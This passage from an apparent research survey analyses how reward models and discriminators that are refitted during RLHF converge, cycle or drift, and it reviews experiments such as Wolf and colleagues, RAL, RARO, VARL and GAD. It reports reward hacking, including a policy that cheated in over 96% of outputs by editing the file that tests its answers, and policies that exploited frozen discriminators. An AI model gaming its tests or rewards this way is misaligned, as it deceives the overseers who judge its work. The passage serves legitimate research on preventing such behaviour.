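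More importantly, the policy in this example can only be too long or too short, so every round produces data about the one thing that matters. Language models can vary in many more ways, and past rounds may hold no information about the next mistake. Khorsandi and colleagues constructed a worst case in which each round of retraining adds a new dimension. In that case, no weighting of past rounds can reduce the factor by which the error is multiplied each round to less than half the feedback factor. In one dimension with g = 3, by contrast, pooling removes the error after a few rounds.

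Gauthier and colleagues simulated a linear reward model on outputs with 50 dimensions, only three of which affected the true score. The reward model started with small random weights on the other 47. Ordinary iterative training increasingly exploited those 47 dimensions, and the true score fell. In an idealised version, they found that the policy settles past the best point even along the direction it moves in. The length example avoids this because its reward model learns from score differences, whereas theirs had to fit absolute scores without an intercept.

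One dimension also rules out cycles that come from the preferences themselves, because a correction on a line can only point towards the resting point or away from it. With three responses, labellers may prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, and then the push on the policy is at right angles to its displacement. Chen and colleagues worked out that each round multiplies a small displacement by √(α² + p²), so the loop is unstable and keeps oscillating if this factor exceeds 1. Here α is the extent to which the reference follows the latest policy, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for a fully updated one, and p is the strength of the sideways push, which grows with the labellers' margin of preference, the aggressiveness of the updates and the share of fresh data.

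In the length example the corresponding factor is α − gq, because the push points straight back. Updating the reference therefore lets that loop converge with larger moves, raising the limit on gq from 1 to 2. With cyclic preferences, updating the reference makes convergence harder, and at α = 1 any sideways push prevents it. A developer who had tuned the loop on a one-dimensional problem would choose the wrong reference for cyclic preferences.

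Chen and colleagues also ran their update rule on preferences derived from human ratings of four responses per prompt. In the 118 cases with cycles, the oscillations grew larger on average as the reference followed the policy more closely, and as the updates became more aggressive or used more fresh data. But they compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen rating criterion, which makes cycles more likely than if labellers judged every pair by the same standard.

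## Experiments that refit the reward model repeatedly

A real refit loop can converge, rotate or drift. If it converges, each refit changes the reward model less than the one before. If it rotates, errors that earlier refits corrected come back. If it drifts, the policy moves steadily away from good outputs, or collapses onto a narrow range of bad ones, and does not return.

Most experiments track the policy's average true score, which is a poor way to distinguish these outcomes. In the length example, if the ideal length is 1, each round's reference is the previous policy, and g = 2, the policy alternates between lengths 0 and 2 forever. Both lengths are equally far from the ideal, so the average score never changes. A slow rotation can also look like convergence, because during the first quarter turn the policy approaches the equilibrium and its true score rises and then levels off. It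 takes a longer run to see the policy move away again on the other side.

Wolf and colleagues credit Anthropic researchers with introducing repeated refitting for RLHF in 2022. The Anthropic researchers did this because their reward models were unreliable for the highest-scoring answers, where labels were scarce. Meta used repeated refitting for Llama 2 in 2023, but Wolf and colleagues found no earlier systematic study of how it affects overoptimisation.

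### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf and colleagues used a language model with 410 million parameters as the policy, and reward models with 70 million or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human labellers. The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a set of tasks for simulating RLHF. Every 300 training steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the current reward model and the 7-billion-parameter one. They set β to only 0.0001, which let the policy change enough for overoptimisation to show. They ran each variant for four rounds with eight random seeds, except one, which had four seeds.

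In the first round, the true score collapsed and fell below zero once the KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. By the fourth round, the true score stayed above zero at that divergence in every variant that restarted the policy from its original checkpoint. With pooled labels, the gap between the reward model's score and the true score narrowed from round to round. Gains were small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every variant.

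Average scores can agree even when a reward model badly misjudges the best and worst answers, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and spread. Within each round, the two distributions first moved closer together as the policy reached the kind of output that the latest labels covered, then separated again as the policy moved beyond it. They separated fastest in the first round but still did so in the fourth, so each refit delayed the separation within a round without preventing it.

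**Which labels to keep.** Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Pooling may have helped by damping oscillation, as it does in the length example. But it also gives the reward model more data. By the fourth round, the model has comparisons from 4,000 prompts, rather than the 1,000 it would have from the latest round alone. Wolf and colleagues also tried drawing equally on every round while keeping the total fixed, and this did only slightly better than using the latest round. Most of the benefit of pooling therefore seems to have come from the amount of data, so it is little evidence of whether there was any oscillation to damp.

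**Which reward models to use.** Averaging all past reward models has exactly the same effect as pooling their data in the length example, but not with neural networks. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of past models, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' parameters. With 70-million-parameter reward models, neither averaging scores nor averaging parameters clearly beat using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, the average score and the lowest score both came close to the results of pooling by the fourth round. One possible reason for the difference is that a small model fitted to one round's data gives nearly arbitrary scores to another round's outputs, so averaging several adds little information.

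Restarting the policy each round from its supervised checkpoint, before any reinforcement learning, was the most robust choice. Continuing from the previous round's policy was the worst. That policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Its outputs had also lost variety, which gave further training a narrower range of samples to learn from. Starting each round partway between the previous round's initial and final policies produced steady improvement, which was greater with the larger reward model, but the seeds that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

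The failure to recover is the clearest case of drift in these experiments. A better reward model did not help much because the policy had already moved to a point from which training could not easily bring it back. Restarting the policy each round avoids this, but the policy then has to relearn everything and can move only as far as one round allows.

Restarting the policy each round also makes the experiment a weak test for rotation, because only the labels and the reward model carry information from one round to the next. A cycle could still occur, as it does in the length example with a fixed reference, but four rounds are too few to show a cycle that takes ten or twenty. The steady gains with the latest labels alone are evidence against the runaway overshooting that the length example produces at g = 3.

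Wolf and colleagues did not claim convergence either. They call a reward model stable if training a policy against it and then refitting on that policy's outputs gives back the same reward model. One requirement of the known guarantee of fast convergence to a stable reward model is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. They point out that reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, because a slight change in scores can make a very different policy optimal. This is the same problem as a large g in the length example.

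### The effect of the policy on the next reward model

Ordinary policy training treats the reward model as fixed, even though the policy's outputs will become the next reward model's training data. It therefore omits the part of the total derivative that accounts for the policy's effect on the refit. Zheng and colleagues restored this part for actor-critic methods. Gauthier and colleagues call it the parameter-steering term, because it measures how the policy steers the reward model's future parameters.

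The term becomes easier to read as a change to each output's reward. If the reward model minimises squared error, with no penalty on its parameters, a policy that follows the total derivative is in effect training against

r̃(y) = r_φ(y) − w(y)·(r_φ(y) − U(y))

where

w(y) = ḡᵀ H⁻¹ ∇_φ r_φ(y)

Here ḡ is the average of ∇_φ r_φ over the policy's outputs, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the reward model's loss. The weight w(y) measures how much correcting the score of y would change the scores of the policy's other outputs. When w(y) is positive, the policy gets less reward for an overrated output and more for an underrated one.

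The steering term, like the coupling block c, contains the reward model's error. It vanishes when the reward model is exact, so it matters only where the policy can still change the reward model. If the reward model stores a separate score for every output, then w(y) = 1 and r̃(y) = U(y), which matches what Wen and colleagues proved for such critics.

Without this term, training can end in what Gauthier and colleagues call "alignment collapse", where the policy exploits the reward model's blind spots and refitting on the resulting data fails to bring it to the equilibrium that a foresighted policy would reach. They argue that the foresighted equilibrium is better aligned with what labellers want, but whether it is depends on the reward model. With the straight-line reward model in the length example, a policy that anticipated the refit stopped halfway to the ideal length.

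### Two usable versions of the correction

Computing H⁻¹ for a large network is impractical. Gauthier and colleagues therefore replace H with the identity matrix and ḡ with the output's own gradient, which turns the correction into

−(r_φ(y) − U(y)) · ‖∇_φ r_φ(y)‖²

The weight can no longer be negative, so this version always penalises overrated outputs. But it requires the true score U(y) for every output while the policy is training, and developers who had those scores would have little need for a reward model.

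A second approximation avoids the true score. Suppose the reward model takes one gradient step on output y. To first order, its score for y changes by an amount proportional to the expression above. The last change in the score can therefore stand in for the correction:

r_t(y) − r_{t−1}(y)

where r_t is the current reward model and r_{t−1} the one before it. If the latest refit lowered the score of an answer, the answer was probably overrated and may still be, so the policy receives less reward for it than the current reward model would give. Gauthier and colleagues call this the lookahead version.

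It should also damp rotation, although they did not test for that. In the small-step version of the length example, κ is the refitting speed. A policy that adds γ times the slope's current rate of change to the slope itself follows

d²θ/dt² + κ(1 + γ) dθ/dt + κ(θ − a) = 0

The correction multiplies the friction by 1 + γ and leaves the stiffness unchanged. At κ = 0.01, about 73% of the swing remains after each turn of the uncorrected loop, compared with less than 3% when γ = 9. The resting point is still the ideal length, because the slope has stopped changing there and the correction is zero. In this example the approximation works better than the exact steering term, which moves the resting point.

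### From a simulated peak to a language model

In the ten-dimensional simulation by Gauthier and colleagues, the true score was a bell-shaped peak with a height of 10. In each round, the policy took 15 steps and the reward model then received five new samples. The uncorrected policy first moved towards the peak, then drifted away as it exploited a reward model that was too small to represent the peak accurately. When the correction used true scores, the policy settled close to the peak across five seeds.

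The earlier remedies, widening the reward model or keeping all past samples, largely removed this drift without any correction. Wolf and colleagues also found that larger reward models helped.

The simulation ran for 4,000 rounds, long enough to reveal a slow cycle, and the true score showed none. However, the true score depends only on the distance from the peak, so it would stay constant if the policy circled the peak at a constant distance. The learning rate also fell by a factor of 50 during the run, and the random spread of the policy's outputs fell by a factor of 100, so the policy could barely move late in training. This would make almost any loop appear to settle.

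The language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, as the policy. The reward model was a separate network with only its final layer trainable. Training lasted 500 rounds with one prompt each. In every round, the policy wrote eight short answers, and the system chose the one with the highest corrected or uncorrected score and trained the policy to imitate it. The system then trained the reward model on a comparison between that answer and a reference answer.

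Gauthier and colleagues compared the finished models on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. They had another language model judge the answers without showing it which method had produced each one.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with true scores, against no correction | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
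| Lookahead correction, against no correction | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Correction with true scores, against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2% is hard to attribute to foresight alone. That version had access to the label source's ratings of all eight candidates, while the uncorrected version had only the rating of the answer it had already chosen. The label source was also a frozen copy of the policy's own starting model, and it scored each answer by the probability it assigned to the text. Penalising answers with low scores would therefore keep the policy close to its starting point, much as a KL penalty does, and some of the gain in truthfulness may have come from that.

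The lookahead result is a fairer test of the idea, but the evidence is weaker. Gauthier and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029 from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. They trained each method only once, so the p-value reflects variation between questions, not between runs. The estimate of the reward model's error seems sound, since it had the right sign for about 93% of the candidates they checked. It also changed which answer the system chose in 224 of the 500 rounds.

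The corrected model did worse on at least one of the examples that Gauthier and colleagues print. Asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, the version with true scores declined to answer, whereas the uncorrected model correctly said that none do. All three models scored about 49% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped in every direction, so that there is a single best fit and it moves smoothly as the policy changes. This assumption fails for neural networks, and Gauthier and colleagues found negative curvature at every checkpoint they examined, which contradicts it. They also found that the simplified correction pushed the policy in almost the same direction as the one with H⁻¹, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956, so the simplification appears to do little harm in that simulation.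 But without convexity, neither version necessarily predicts how the reward model will move after a full refit.

The scale was also small, since all the training ran on a laptop and the answers during training were at most 32 tokens long. The test compared only the finished models, so it could show that one method ended up better than another, but not whether any of them had converged, drifted or circled during training.

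### Refitting without new labels

Fresh human labels are the main cost of a refit. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refitted the reward model on the original comparisons instead, but gave more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. The ideal weight is

π_now(y_w) π_now(y_l) / (π_old(y_w) π_old(y_l))

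where π_old is the policy that wrote the pair, y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. If the current policy is ten times as likely to produce a pair as the old one was, the pair counts ten times as much. The policy can therefore influence the reward model even though nobody labels anything new, so c need not be zero. The weights cannot supply information about outputs that never appeared in the original data, however.

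Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise online posts. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model both to supply the labels and to measure how often the finished policy's summaries beat reference summaries. For a 1-billion-parameter policy, the win rate averaged over three seeds was 62.9% with ordinary training, 71.4% with two stages and 73.6% with three. For a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, it rose from 64.9% to 79.8% with three stages. On a chatbot task, the third stage slightly improved one model's score and lowered another's from 25.3% to 24.5%.

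The refit accounts for only part of these gains. At the start of each stage, Ackermann and colleagues also moved the reference for the KL penalty to the latest policy. In a single-seed comparison, ordinary training scored 59.6%, and moving the reference while keeping the original reward model scored 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The weights were also nearly equal, because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 to keep a few extreme pairs from dominating. This turns a ratio of a million into about 1.014.

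Ackermann and colleagues also found that refitting after every 100,000 training samples worked better than refitting after every 50,000 or 25,000, although in the length example shorter moves between refits make the loop steadier. In their experiments, each refit also reset the value function, a helper network that estimates the expected reward during policy training. They suspect that frequent resets left it inaccurate for much of the time. They do not claim that their method always converges to the best policy, and two or three stages are too few to tell whether it does.

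### Checkable answers and other short loops

Some tasks allow a program to check the answer, which gives the reward model an easy source of accurate labels. *Cooper* (2025) trains the policy and the reward model together on such tasks, and combines the reward model's scores with rule-based checks. Updating the reward model during training countered the exploitation that occurred when it stayed fixed, and the combination outperformed either kind of reward alone. The method relies on an outside language model to update the reward model. This supports refitting as a defence against overoptimisation, but better final results do not show whether the policy and reward model cycled during training.

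*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also alternates between updating the two models, with two policy updates and one reward-model update per round. Both models were still improving in the second and final round. Improvement over two rounds is compatible with convergence, slow rotation, or a drift that has not yet begun.

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) reports a longer experiment with pooled labels and a restarted policy, in which an unwanted habit that tended to accompany good answers kept growing through the third round. The habit grew more slowly in the fourth round and was largely suppressed in the fifth, when quality also improved less. If the experiment had stopped after three rounds, refitting would have appeared not to work. The experiment ended too soon to show whether the habit would return.

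The experiments with the most detailed measurements compare as follows:

| Experiment | Length | Convergence | Rotation | Drift or collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | 4 rounds | Suggestive, from the narrowing score gap | Only very short cycles that affect the true score | Detectable, and found in continued policies |
| Gauthier and colleagues, simulation | 4,000 rounds | Detectable, but shrinking steps favour it | Detectable if it affects the true score | Detectable, and found with a small reward model |
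| Gauthier and colleagues, Llama | 500 rounds | Not detectable from final answers | Not detectable from final answers | Only as a difference between methods |
| Ackermann and colleagues | 2 or 3 stages | Too short | Too short | Detectable from the true score |
| Hahm and colleagues | 5 rounds | Too short | Only a quick return of the habit | Detectable for the habit they tracked |

### A direct test for cycling

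A better test would look for the return of old errors. The developer saves the reward model from every round, together with a sample of the policy's answers to a fixed set of prompts. The label source compares each sample with the same reference answers, which gives the true win rate W_i for the answers from round i. Every saved reward model then scores every saved sample. If the reward model from round j predicts a win rate of P_ij for the answers from round i, its error is

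E_ij = P_ij − W_i

A positive value means the reward model overrates those answers. Using win rates avoids the problem that one reward model can give higher scores overall than another.

The length example shows what to look for, using average score gains over length 0 instead of win rates. The table shows how successive reward models score the first trained policy's answers. Each reward model learns only from the latest comparisons, each round uses the previous policy as its reference, and the ideal length is 1.

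| Loop | Error in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 2, which cycles | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| g = 0.5, which converges | +0.13 | −0.13 | −0.25 | −0.31 |

In the cycling loop, the second reward model corrects the overestimate, but the overestimate returns in the third. The policy's true score is the same in every round, so the usual measurements would not reveal the cycling. In the converging loop, the error settles towards about −0.38 rather than zero, because a straight line fitted near the ideal length is wrong about answers further away. Since an error can persist even when the loop converges, the sign of rotation is an error that keeps coming back.

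In a drifting loop, the reward model that the policy had just trained against would overrate each new sample, while W_i fell from round to round. Errors about the older samples might stay corrected, because the policy keeps finding new errors.

An error that returns matters only if the policy exploits it again. In a true cycle, the policy would become less likely to write an answer after a refit corrected that answer's score, then more likely to write it after the error returned.

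Chance could produce a similar pattern in a single run, since reward models trained on the same data with different seeds also disagree. The developer should therefore train several reward models per round and check whether the old errors that return are larger than the differences between these models. A control run could then train the reward model on the labelled outputs of a different run, so that the policy cannot influence the reward model it trains against. If old errors return at regular intervals in the normal run but not in the control, the policy's influence on its own reward model is the likely cause.

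Pooling labels across rounds and restarting the policy each time are sensible choices for a developer, but they could suppress the cycling that the test is meant to find. A search for cycling should therefore include runs that use only the latest labels, continue from the previous policy and keep the learning rate constant. Neither Wolf and colleagues nor Gauthier and colleagues reported such a test, although the averaging variants in Wolf and colleagues' study already scored new outputs with old reward models.

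Running more rounds would be manageable at small scale. Doubling the number of rounds quadruples the number of scores the reward models must produce but only doubles the number of labels. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds in about 35 hours on one graphics processor, not counting the final scoring. At that rate, forty rounds would take about two weeks. On tasks with checkable answers, a program could supply the labels for even longer runs.

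## Language models trained against real discriminators

If fixed labels keep the refit loop from behaving like a GAN, language models trained against real discriminators should be harder to stabilise. Researchers have built several such systems since 2025. Their reward comes from a network that learns to distinguish the policy's text from reference text, so an answer's score depends on how often the policy writes it. Some papers call this network a judge or a critic, but it does the job of a GAN's discriminator.

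### One system step by step

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) introduced Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). In one experiment, a policy with 32 billion parameters learned to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only a title. The discriminator had 235 billion parameters, and about 20,000 real grant abstracts served as references.

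In each step, the policy takes 64 titles and writes 16 abstracts for each, reasoning before it answers. The discriminator receives a title and one abstract, without the reasoning, and outputs A for a real abstract or B for a generated one. The policy's reward is D, the probability that the discriminator gives to A, or zero if the output is badly formatted. The learning algorithm, GRPO, compares each abstract only with the others for the same title. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 would become about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so the update would make the first abstract more likely and the last one less likely. A KL penalty with β = 0.01 keeps the policy near its starting point. The discriminator then takes its own training step on a mixture of real and generated abstracts.

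Bou and colleagues added three devices to stabilize this loop. An update gate skips the discriminator's step whenever its recent accuracy exceeds 75%, for up to 50 steps in a row, to keep it from becoming too far ahead of the policy to give a useful signal. A replay buffer fills a third of each batch with abstracts from the last 500 steps and their real counterparts, which helps the discriminator continue to detect the policy's earlier strategies. The third device computes rewards using a running average of the discriminator's weights, which moves 0.5% of the way to the newest weights at each update. The averaging smooths the reward but makes it lag by about 200 updates. In the length example, lag made circling more likely when the policy moved in small steps.

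Biomedical researchers who compared a generated abstract with a real one mistook the real one for the fake 44% of the time before the policy's training and 55% of the time after it. During training, the discriminator's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered. This looks like GAN cycling, but the gate could produce the same pattern by itself, because it lets the discriminator learn only when accuracy is below a threshold. While the discriminator is not learning, the policy gets better at fooling it, until accuracy drops below the threshold. The discriminator then learns until it catches up and the gate closes again.

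The other evidence is mixed. The discriminator stayed accurate on replayed abstracts, so its old errors did not return, although training on those abstracts would tend to prevent that. Bou and colleagues also report that the policy kept using features that had stopped fooling the discriminator, whereas a policy going in circles would drop them and return to them later. But the rate at which outside language models mistook the policy's abstracts for real ones also fell and recovered several times, so the fluctuations were not confined to the discriminator's scores.

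### When the references settle the answer

RAL was more stable on multiplication, where each problem has only one right answer. On products of four-digit numbers, a policy trained against a discriminator with 4 billion parameters reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 93.8% for a policy rewarded by a program that checked the product. The discriminator's accuracy fell towards 50%, as it would at a GAN's ideal equilibrium.

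A short calculation suggests why. The formula for a GAN's best discriminator gives an answer y the score

D(y) = p_ref(y) / (p_ref(y) + π_θ(y))

where p_ref(y) is the probability that the reference answer is y. For a multiplication problem, this is 1 for the correct product and 0 for everything else. The correct answer therefore scores 1/(1 + π_θ(y)), which falls from nearly 1 to ½ as the policy improves, while every wrong answer scores 0. The scores move, but the ranking does not. GRPO even cancels the movement, because it divides by the standard deviation. If the correct answers in a group score 0.6 and the wrong ones score 0, the update is the same as if the correct ones had scored 1. The labels record only where an answer came from, yet an ideal discriminator trained on them would reward the policy exactly as a checking program does.

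Poems are different because many kinds are acceptable. Suppose half the reference poems rhyme, but 90% of the policy's do. The ideal discriminator then scores rhymed poems at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 0.36, and unrhymed ones at 0.83, which pushes the policy away from rhyme. If the policy overshoots and writes 90% unrhymed poems, the two scores swap. Which kind of poem scores higher therefore depends on the policy, as in a GAN, so a policy that follows an outdated discriminator can cycle between mostly rhymed and mostly unrhymed poems.

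Another reference-only system shows the same contrast between tasks. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained one language model as both policy and discriminator, a method they call RARO. The discriminator receives an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, and must pick the expert's or declare a tie. The rewards stayed stable on mathematics problems and on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. On poetry, both the rewards and the quality of the poems oscillated, although quality rose overall. Cai and colleagues suggest that some of the oscillation may reflect real ambiguity, such as several equally good poetic styles, which fits the calculation above. However, the poetry run used a 7-billion-parameter model and the two stable runs used 1.5-billion-parameter models, so the task may not be the only cause.

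The tie option addresses a problem near the equilibrium. When the policy's answers match the expert's, a discriminator without this option can only guess, which makes the policy's reward random. RARO gives the discriminator a reward of 1 for a correct pick and about 0.55 for a tie, so a tie has a higher expected reward whenever the discriminator's chance of picking correctly is below about 55%. The policy then gets a fixed reward instead of a random one.

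Real discriminators also depart from the ideal in useful ways. On a chemistry task that required working out a molecule's formula, RAL reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 67.9% for training with a checking program. Bou and colleagues suggest that the discriminator helped by giving different scores to different wrong answers, so the policy could learn even from a group of answers that were all wrong. The discriminator's capacity also mattered, much as the reward model's did in label-fitted loops. On a coding version of Countdown, the policy reached 71.8% with a small discriminator and 87.8% with one about nineteen times larger.

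### Adding a verifier or a task reward

A developer can also stabilize the training loop by keeping part of the reward fixed. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called VARL, which multiplies D by the result of an automatic check, so an output earns D if it passes and nothing if it fails. A failing output can never outrank a passing one, however the discriminator changes, so any cycling in the discriminator's preferences can only affect the choice among outputs that pass.

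VARL also has its own ways of stabilising training. Only the discriminator trains for the first 20 steps. After that, half of its generated examples come from recent outputs and half from a random sample of the whole run, and the discriminator skips an update when its accuracy on the latest batch reaches 80%. The reward is the probability D, which stays between 0 and 1. Damani and colleagues considered using the log-odds instead, but these are unbounded and can make the policy's updates very noisy. RAL uses the probability rather than the log-odds for the same reason.

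Damani and colleagues tested VARL on a version of Countdown in which the policy could cheat by editing the file that tests its answer. With ordinary training on the test result, the policy cheated in more than 96% of outputs, whether the KL penalty had strength 0, 0.001 or 0.01. With VARL, cheating rose briefly around step 30, then fell and ended at about 1%. They suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that an output came from the policy.

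This can't be the whole explanation, because 10% of the reference solutions also cheated. An ideal discriminator would favour cheating whenever the policy cheated less often than the references, which would push the rate back up towards 10%. The run lasted about 117 steps (15,000 prompts at 128 per step), which may have been too few for this to happen and was too few to show whether cheating would have come back.

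On story writing, a task with no single right answer, VARL did oscillate. When the discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely. Training became much steadier, and the reward higher, when the discriminator instead read short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. These descriptions leave out many of the superficial features that the discriminator could otherwise rely on and the policy could change in response.

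*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to play chords to a live melody without access to the upcoming notes. A reward for harmony alone led the policy to repeat a few safe chords, so the paper adds a realism score of −log(1 − D), where D is the output of a discriminator that receives only the chords. Because the two rewards are added rather than multiplied, a convincing accompaniment that fits the melody badly can still earn reward. The realism score also has no upper limit.

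For the first 200 steps, Wu and colleagues updated the discriminator once for every five policy updates. After that, they updated it only when the average realism score over the last three policy updates exceeded 1, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63 and means that the policy was fooling the discriminator more often than not. When they removed the realism score but kept the KL penalty and an entropy bonus, harmony stayed strong but variety fell. This shows that the discriminator was useful, but it doesn't show that the update schedule was necessary, because the comparison removed both.

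R-AIRL, which applies adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to reasoning, is a partly anchored variant of the reference-only approach. According to Bou and colleagues, it requires experts' written reasoning and also trains its reward on deliberately corrupted versions of that reasoning. The corrupted examples do not depend on the policy, so they should make the reward less sensitive to changes in the policy.

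### Freezing the discriminator and removing the stabilisers

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small models to imitate the commercial model GPT-5-Chat using only its text outputs. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains the discriminator with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs in which the teacher's response is always labeled as better than the student's.

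Ye and colleagues also tried freezing the discriminator. After about 300 steps, the student had learned to exploit it with responses of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's averaged about 330. They saw no such exploitation when they kept updating the discriminator. They describe that version as stable over thousands of steps, but their schedule included only about 1,600 adversarial steps out of 2,400.

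In RAL's experiment on biomedical abstracts, 125 of 128 abstracts sampled at the end of training against a frozen discriminator were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. The policy trained against an updated discriminator kept producing varied abstracts and learned to write about biomedicine. This comparison is less controlled than GAD's, because the frozen discriminator was a different model from the updated one and gave only all-or-nothing rewards. The frozen-discriminator failures in both experiments are overoptimisation, which also happens with a frozen reward model, so they don't distinguish the two kinds of loop.

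Only two of these systems provide direct evidence about what happens without a particular stabiliser:

| System and task | Removed | Full method | Without it | Ordinary fine-tuning on the references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAD, chat score | Discriminator warm-up | 50.8 | 49.0 | 49.2 |
| GAD, chat score | Policy warm-up | 50.8 | 49.7 | 49.2 |
| RARO, mathematics accuracy | Replay buffer | 41.3% | 35.4% | 35.7% |
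| RARO, mathematics accuracy | Pairwise comparison | 41.3% | 36.9% | 35.7% |
| RARO, mathematics accuracy | Tie option | 41.3% | 38.6% | 35.7% |

Cai and colleagues observed the policy cycling through a fixed set of tricks that fooled the discriminator, and added a replay buffer to stop it. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a language model cycling. The replay buffer ablation was on mathematics, so it also complicates the calculation for tasks with one right answer. That calculation assumed an ideal discriminator, but a discriminator that no longer detects old tricks can change its ranking even when the correct answer stays the same.

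Each of RARO's accuracies has a standard error of nearly two points, which reflects only the choice of test questions. Removing the buffer lowers accuracy by a little over two standard errors of the difference, and removing the tie option lowers it by only about one.

GAD's warm-up results concern the balance between the student and discriminator more than cycling. Without its warm-up, the discriminator gave too little useful feedback, and the student barely improved on its fine-tuned starting point. Making the discriminator at least twice as large also lowered GAD's scores slightly, which Ye and colleagues take to mean that the two models should be evenly matched. In RAL, by contrast, larger discriminators generally helped, but RAL's gate also stopped them from learning when they got too far ahead.

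The GAD and RARO experiments, and RAL's experiments on checkable tasks, all reported results from the best checkpoint or evaluation during training, so an unstable run that swung between good and bad performance could still score well.

In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) dispute that GAD is stable and offer a method without a moving discriminator. They sample the student's responses once, before training, and then use a standard preference-training method to make the teacher's responses more likely and the student's old ones less likely. The policy cannot affect this fixed comparison data, so rotation between two learners is impossible. SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 comparisons and trained ten times as fast. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so their description of GAD as severely unstable deserves some caution, but their results suggest that imitating a chat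 model doesn't require a moving discriminator.

A discriminator may help more with harder reasoning. Cai and colleagues tried a similar kind of preference training, with fresh samples in each of three rounds, and a 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.9% on mathematics. With RARO, which trains the model against a discriminator, the score was 57.5%.

### How label-fitted loops compare

These papers seem at first to support a distinction between discriminators and reward models. They discuss cycling, forgetting and balance as familiar problems, and most include protections against them. Wolf and colleagues, by contrast, refitted a reward model to labels for four rounds without a gate or an averaged reward model, and saw steady gains.

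But the label-fitted loop had protections too. Pooling labels across rounds works much like a replay buffer, and Wolf and colleagues' most robust variants restarted the policy from its original checkpoint in every round, which is more drastic than anything in RAL or VARL. Not all discriminator loops need elaborate stabilisers, either. Ye and colleagues reported stable training for GAD and describe using only a warm-up and a weak KL penalty, with no mention of a replay buffer or an update gate.

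The difference in the number of updates is a bigger obstacle to the comparison. Wolf and colleagues replaced the reward model only a few times, while a discriminator may update hundreds or thousands of times. If the cycle that RARO's developers saw took even ten updates, four refits would have been too few to show it. Gauthier and colleagues ran 500 rounds with a language model and preference labels but compared only the finished models.

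KL penalties are a less likely explanation. Wolf and colleagues used a KL coefficient (β) of 0.0001, compared with 0.001 in GAD and RARO and 0.005 to 0.05 in RAL. These values are only roughly comparable because the rewards have different scales, but they give no reason to think a stronger penalty kept the label-fitted loop stable. VARL used no KL penalty on two of its three tasks.

Model size is harder to rule out. Wolf and colleagues' reward models had at most 160 million parameters, while the discriminators here had from 600 million to 235 billion. Larger discriminators may detect finer differences, which the policy is then optimized for, but they also gave RAL a better reward. The largest models were also used on the most open-ended tasks, so the published runs cannot separate the effect of size from that of the kind of task.

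Comparing discriminator loops with each other is more informative than comparing them with the refit loop. The same methods gave steadier rewards on mathematics than on poems, stories and abstracts. This supports the proposed explanation for why the two kinds of loop differ, which is that training is steadier when the ranking of answers stays the same as the policy changes. Accurate quality labels would also keep the ranking of poems stable, as long as the reward model could represent them. But the evidence is indirect, because none of these studies changed only the type of label.

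RARO's poetry task would be a good place to try that, because Cai and colleagues already use another language model to judge the finished poems. The discriminator would learn to pick the expert's poem from each pair in one run, and the poem the outside judge preferred in the other. Both runs would use the same network, the same kind of pairs and the same number of updates, with no replay buffer. If the rewards oscillated in the first run and settled in the second, the labels would be the likely reason.

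## Human labels as ground truth and how they can fail

Human labels give the reward model a fixed target. When the policy starts to write a kind of answer that the earlier comparisons did not cover, the developer can also ask people to judge it.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much it helps to collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes. A 9-billion-parameter policy was trained on the choices of a simulated labeller, a much larger model trained on real human choices. The offline method compared only responses from the initial policy. The best method updated the policy and the reward model after every 64 comparisons, and it matched the offline method's result at 200,000 comparisons with fewer than 20,000. Freshness explains only part of this gain, because the best method also sampled sixteen responses to each prompt and requested a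 label for the pair on which an ensemble of 100 reward estimates disagreed most.

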